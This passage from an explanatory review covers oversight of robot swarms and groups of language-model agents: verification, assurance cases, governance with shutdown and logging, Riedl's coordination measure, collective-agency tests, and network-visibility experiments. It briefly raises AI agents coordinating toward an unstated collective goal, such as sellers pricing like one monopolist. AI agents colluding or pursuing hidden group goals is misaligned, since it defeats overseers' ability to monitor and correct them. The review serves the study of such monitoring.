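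A proof for three robots does not cover four, so *parameterised verification* aims to prove a requirement for every group size at once. Some methods work by finding a cutoff, a size beyond which extra members can't create any new way to break the requirement. If the cutoff is five, checking groups of up to five also covers groups of 5,000. No method works for every system, so the available ones apply only to restricted kinds of models, typically of agents with a limited number of states and simple interactions. Schupp and colleagues object that existing ways of verifying larger swarms leave out the robots' physical motion, which may cause the unexpected behaviour.

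### Assurance over a swarm's lifetime

Developers can combine proofs with other evidence to argue that a swarm's emergent behaviour is safe. In 2023, Dhaminda Abeywickrama and colleagues proposed AERoS, a process for building such an argument, which they adapted from existing guidance for machine learning. Developers define the system's scope and safety requirements, gather data, design the behaviour, verify it and then deploy it, collecting evidence at each stage. The researchers illustrated the process with a robot swarm that runs a public cloakroom. The argument makes gaps in the evidence easier to find, but its strength is limited by the quality of the tests and proofs that support it.

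*On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) also covers what happens after deployment. It builds on ten questions from Hunt and Hauert, three about individual robots and seven about the swarm or its use as a whole. For example, a developer should ask whether a single robot could hurt someone and, separately, whether the emergent behaviour could.

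Their example of a courier service shows why both questions matter. Each delivery robot might stop safely whenever a person comes near, but the robots could still gather at a hospital entrance and block it. Testing one robot would not reveal this, and counting delivered parcels might not either.

Under their proposal, engineers and people affected by the swarm assess its risks before design starts and again after testing. Once the swarm is running, operators can remove a single robot or shut down the whole swarm. They record each robot's battery level, sensor readings, movements and behaviour. A governance board has access to these records and can order changes. It monitors the swarm closely at first, less closely if there are few surprises, and closely again after a serious accident. An independent team investigates any such accident.

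Winfield and colleagues applied their risk assessment to four fictional swarms and knew of no commercial swarm on which to try it. They acknowledge that such assessments are subjective and can miss risks. The cost is also likely to be considerable, because robots that coordinate locally don't automatically produce central records or return when called, so operators would have to build the equipment for both.

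### Measuring whether agents coordinate

An overseer with records of a running group can test whether its members are coordinating or just working side by side. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) develops such a test using a guessing game. Ten agents each pick a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target. They do better if some adjust more than others.

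One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group predicts its own future with how well its members do separately:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

*V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, and *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess, measured against an equal share of the target. *I* is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. A positive *S* means that the group's present state provides more information about its future than the sum of what each member provides separately.

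For example, suppose two robots each go left or right every day. Each robot's choice looks random, but the two either match every day of a run or differ every day, with equal probability. Knowing whether they match today gives one bit of information about whether they will match tomorrow. Knowing where only one of them went gives none, so *S* = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

Now suppose both robots always go the same way, they repeat that choice every day, and *V* is the direction they take. Either robot's direction today is enough to predict *V* tomorrow, so *S* = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The measure can therefore be negative for an obviously coordinated group, because it subtracts the same information once for every agent that carries it. For this reason Riedl also used other measures, including how well pairs and trios of agents predict what comes next.

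Riedl compared the results with scores computed after shifting the agents' records in time relative to one another. The shift preserves each agent's habits but destroys any coordination between them, so these are the scores to expect without coordination.

The main experiment had 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 for each of three prompts. The first prompt only explained the game, the second also gave every agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Success rates did not differ clearly between the prompts. But trios of agents reliably predicted the group's next error only with the third prompt, and agents in these groups also settled into more distinct roles. An overseer who saw only the success rates would have missed this difference.

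The measure is far less useful for judging a single group. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual threshold for statistical significance on *S*, fewer than the roughly 5% that would pass by chance in a well-calibrated test. The evidence for coordination became strong only when Riedl pooled the groups. Complementary and overlapping information predicted success only when a group had both.

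Four other models gave broadly similar results, except that the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate. The test requires every agent's choice in every round, and here those choices were guesses, which are already numbers. To apply the test to agents that write reports, an overseer would first have to sort the reports into a few categories, and the result could depend on how the overseer sorted them.

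### When a group acts as one agent

Coordinated agents might also pursue a goal that none of them has individually. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose treating a group as a single agent if a simple causal model with one goal-directed agent correctly predicts the behaviour described by a detailed model of the members, including when someone changes the conditions. They exclude empty explanations, such as a goal that rates all outcomes equally, because these fit any behaviour.

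Their main example is a learning system with two parts. An actor chooses the action that a critic rates highest, and the critic adjusts its ratings to predict the reward. Suppose action A gives a reward of 3 and action B gives 7. Neither part maximises the reward itself, but once the ratings are accurate, the pair chooses B. If someone raises A's reward to 9 and the critic learns the new value, the pair switches to A. Modelling the pair as a single agent that seeks reward predicts both choices.

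The same reasoning could apply to the sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment. If they adjusted their prices to a change in wholesale cost just as a single monopolist would, an overseer would have reason to treat them as one agent, even if each seller's only instruction was to maximise its own profit.

Jørgensen and colleagues also used their framework to measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into a collective agent. They discuss groups of language models as a possible application, but have not yet shown that the method can find a hidden collective goal in such a group. Looking for one would need a causal model of the group, or enough experiments to build that model, and an overseer who has only the final outcomes has neither.

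### Changing who sees whom

An overseer who controls the system can also change how the agents influence one another. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested this with ten copies of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which played six games of 20 rounds each. By default, each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added up to 90 links, the maximum, each of which let one agent see another's past actions.

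The table shows the group's total payoff, with earlier rounds weighted slightly more. In the guessing game, the payoff is the negative of the distance from the target, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Game | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|
| Try an unknown option or take a safe reward | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guess numbers that add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Join a hunt that succeeds only if all ten take part | 2,082 | 2,408 |
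| Contribute to a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Contribute to a project that pays only after reaching a total | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than seven go | 192 | 125 |

More visibility tended to help in the first two games, where the agents' interests largely agreed. The hunt, which the agents usually managed even without links, showed no reliable trend. In the last three games, where an agent can gain at the others' expense, more visibility tended to lower the payoff.

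The shared pool had the largest fall. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens a round, and each token returned 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the contributor. The totals imply that average contributions fell from about 13 tokens to about 6. Agents that saw low contributions tended to lower their own. In principle, they could have copied high contributions instead, so whether contributions rose or fell depended on this model's behavior as well as the rules.

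In the project with a threshold, the payoff fell as the researchers added links, recovered almost completely at 70 links, and then dropped to its lowest point at 90. An overseer who tested only two numbers of links could easily draw the wrong conclusion about their effect.

The pattern of links mattered too. Ilami and Heydari compared four layouts, each with 40 links. In the three games with conflicting interests, the worst layout had two closely connected communities joined by a narrow bridge. Its payoff was 13% to 33% lower than the best layout's. Ilami and Heydari suspect that harmful habits became entrenched in each community, but the experiment can't confirm this because the layouts differed in several ways at once.

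The intervention is easy to make because it changes only the text that the agents read. The overseer can still keep a full record while the agents see little of one another. But the agents in these games couldn't talk, object to a low contribution or punish it. Where they can, seeing one another's actions might discourage free-riding. The researchers also tested only one model, and they adjusted the games in advance so that information had room to make a difference. The results are therefore a good reason to test the effect of visibility among agents before increasing it, but they don't reliably predict how large that effect will be elsewhere.

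### What official guidance recommends

Guidance for organisations that deploy groups of agents has begun to appear. In August 2026 the Australian government published a report that it had commissioned from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, as a follow-up to the institute's 2025 report on risk analysis. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide deployments into three tiers according to who governs the agents:

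- **Singular governance.** One organisation controls every agent, for example in a company's own system for processing insurance claims.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations run agents in a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet on public infrastructure that has no central authority.

They advise an organisation to work out which tier a system belongs to, choose suitable controls, decide whether to deploy at all, and keep monitoring afterwards. It should also recognise which risks it can't control alone. A company that runs every agent can log all their messages and decide who sees whom. In a marketplace it would need the other members to agree to this, and on the open internet it may not know whose agents it is dealing with.

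British Standard BS 8611 offers comparable guidance for robots. According to Winfield and colleagues, it lists 20 ethical hazards and suggests ways to reduce each risk and check that the remedy works. They recommend applying it once to the individual robot and again to the swarm, because it was not written specifically for swarms.

Neither document provides evidence that its advice works. Reid and colleagues base their framework on existing research and conversations with industry, not on a trial comparing organisations that do and don't use it. They deliberately make no policy recommendations. They also warn that some oversight techniques rely on features of current models that may not last. Several controls also require advances that are still missing, including better ways to evaluate groups of agents and common standards for identifying them, they warn.
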